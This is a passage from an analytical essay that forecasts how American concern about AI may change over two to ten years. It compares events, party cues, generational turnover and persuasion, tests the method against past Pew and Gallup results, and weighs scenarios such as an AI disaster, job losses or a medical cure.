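Events and direct experience are the largest source of change at every horizon, accounting for about 90% of the squared total at two years and about 85% at five and ten. Party cues come second. In the middle case, turnover moves opinion more than persuasion does, though a well-funded campaign facing little opposition could move it more than turnover. Even at its maximum of about five points in ten years, turnover would move opinion less than the middle estimate for events.

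This ranking is much more reliable than the estimated sizes, although the effects of events and party cues are hard to separate because people often learn what an event means from a politician.

The estimated sizes depend heavily on the guessed jump rate. If jumps happened in 20% of years, the chance of at least one in two years would rise to 36%, and the high figure for events would rise from 12 to about 15 points. If they happened in 5% of years, the high figure would be about 10 points.

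### Which direction?

Pew's total has been flat since 2023, which gives almost no clue about which way opinion will move. A clear trend might not have helped much either. When Strimling and colleagues projected past trends from 2018 to 2021, they got the direction right for only 60% of opinions, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

They did better, at 68%, with a theory that opinion drifts towards whichever side people can more easily defend on grounds that both liberals and conservatives accept, such as harm and fairness. They showed people a list of general reasons and asked which ones could justify each side. Most worries about AI concern harm, which would favour rising concern, but hopes for better medicine and safer roads are also about preventing harm. Running the same survey on AI would be cheap and would show which side is easier to defend.

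In an October 2026 Ipsos poll reported by Roser, 17% of Americans called AI an "extremely bad" thing for society and 2% called it "extremely good". People who feel strongly are probably harder to win over, so a large fall in concern may be a little less likely than a large rise. Answers about jobs and daily harm also became more negative in the past year. Concern is therefore slightly more likely than not to be higher in 2028 than in 2026, and the evidence doesn't support a firmer forecast for 2036.

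### Testing the method on the past

In November 2021, Pew had asked its question only once and nobody had measured how often opinion on AI jumped, so a forecaster would have had to rely on the GSS rates and the turnover formula. The table shows the ranges a forecaster would have predicted from the GSS rates alone, each with a 90% chance of including the real result. For odd numbers of years, the ranges use the average of the squared changes for the even numbers on either side. The last two rows apply the national rates to one age group, which makes their ranges a little too narrow because smaller samples vary more.

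| Question and span | Starting figure | Predicted range | Actual figure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2021 to 2026 | 37% | 27% to 47% | 52% | Missed by 5 points |
| Pew, 2023 to 2026 | 52% | 45% to 59% | 52% | Correct |
| Gallup, more harm than good, 2023 to 2025 | 40% | 35% to 45% | 31% | Missed by 4 points |
| Pew, ages 18–29, 2023 to 2026 | 42% | 35% to 49% | 55% | Missed by 6 points |
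| Pew, ages 50–64, 2023 to 2026 | 59% | 52% to 66% | 47% | Missed by 5 points |

The 2021 forecast fails badly because, at the GSS rates, a 15-point change should happen about once in a hundred tries. A forecast based on generational turnover would also have got the direction wrong. A forecaster could not have known that ChatGPT would appear a year later, but should have allowed more room for such an event because the subject was so new.

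The forecast made in 2023 gets the national figure exactly right but misses nearly all the changes within groups. Concern moved in opposite directions among the young and the middle-aged, by 12 or 13 points, and in the two parties, by ten. The method would have predicted neither split. It was still more accurate than extending the earlier trend in a straight line. Concern had risen by 15 points in 21 months, and at that rate it would have reached 77% by June 2026, which is 25 points too high.

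Because of these misses, the high figures for events are well above the GSS rates. All three national results would have fallen inside the wider ranges, but that isn't independent evidence that the ranges are right, because the same results helped to set them. Pew's figure in the summer of 2028 will be the first fair test.

A reader's sense that these ranges are too wide or too narrow is a poor guide to how far opinion could move. Experimental History's *You're probably wrong about how things have changed* describes a study in which 943 Americans each estimated past changes on 20 poll questions, drawn at random from a set of 51. On average they exaggerated the change on 57% of the questions and got the direction wrong on 20%. *The accuracy of gist* (Vartanova, Eriksson and Strimling, 2025) reanalysed those answers with two other sets and found people more accurate. About 70% of people who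 thought an opinion had changed got the direction right, and people could tell fast changes from slow ones, though they underestimated the very fastest. Both studies tested estimates of past change, and forecasting is harder.

### What a survey could notice

Pew Research Center (2026) interviewed 3,488 adults in June, with a margin of error of 1.8 points. The difference between two surveys of that size has a larger margin, √2 × 1.8 or about 2.5 points, because both surveys contribute error.

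By that standard, the middle estimate of a two-point change in two years would probably go undetected. The four-point change estimated for five years would be detectable, and the ten-year change would be obvious. If young and old differ by ten points, generational turnover would take about 19 years to move the figure by 2.5 points. The middle estimate for persuasion stays below 2.5 points for all ten years, so a campaign could spend heavily without being able to tell from Pew's survey whether it had worked. Detecting a one-point change would take about 23,000 interviews in each survey.

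The margin of error covers only chance differences in who gets picked, not changes in wording, question order or how people are interviewed. The ten false jumps in Smith's list show how large those effects can be. A sudden ten-point change in one pollster's figure is more believable if another pollster finds it too.

### What would break the estimate

An AI disaster could push concern past every high figure in the table. The largest jump Smith found was in confidence in the American military, which rose by 27 points during the year of the Gulf War. A rise of that size would take concern about AI from 52% to 79%, and about three quarters of the people who now feel equally concerned and excited would have to move into the concerned group. But such a jump can be temporary. Support for higher defence spending rose by about 31 points between 1978 and 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan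 and the hostage crisis in Iran, and had returned to its old level by 1982.

Large job losses would probably change opinion more slowly, and the change would probably last as long as the losses did. The GSS figure for the importance of job security rose from 34.7% in 1980 to 50.8% in 1982, during a recession. The share of Americans who said their finances had worsened rose from 16% in 1973 to 28% in 1975, then fell to 19% by 1978. A similar rise of 10 to 16 points in concern about AI is plausible if people blame AI for the layoffs. The rise might be smaller because 71% already expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, according to McClain and Park.

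A visible medical success, such as a cure that doctors credit to AI, would improve opinion of AI, but past improvements in the technology have won over few people. According to Gallup, between 2023 and 2026 the share of Americans who think AI gives worse medical advice than people do fell by five points and the share who think it drives worse fell by seven, but the share who think it does more harm than good fell by only one. A cure that saved people they knew might change more minds. Negative views can recede within two years, since the share who saw more harm than good had fallen by nine points by 2025. A drop of five to ten points after such a cure seems a reasonable guess, and it would last longer if new treatments kept arriving.

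Near-universal daily use could move opinion either way. Daily users are more positive than people who never use AI, but concern has not eased so far as use has spread. Gallup found that the share of Americans who consider themselves knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% to 70% between 2024 and 2026. Yet among adults under 30, the share with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20% between 2025 and 2026. AI companies are badly placed to change this, since a Quinnipiac University poll found in September that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the companies' leaders.

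Users may be less concerned about AI than non-users only because people who like AI choose to use it. If so, daily use could spread to the people who like it least, for instance because employers require it, without reducing concern at all. A panel survey of the same people before and after they started using AI every day could test whether use itself reduces concern.
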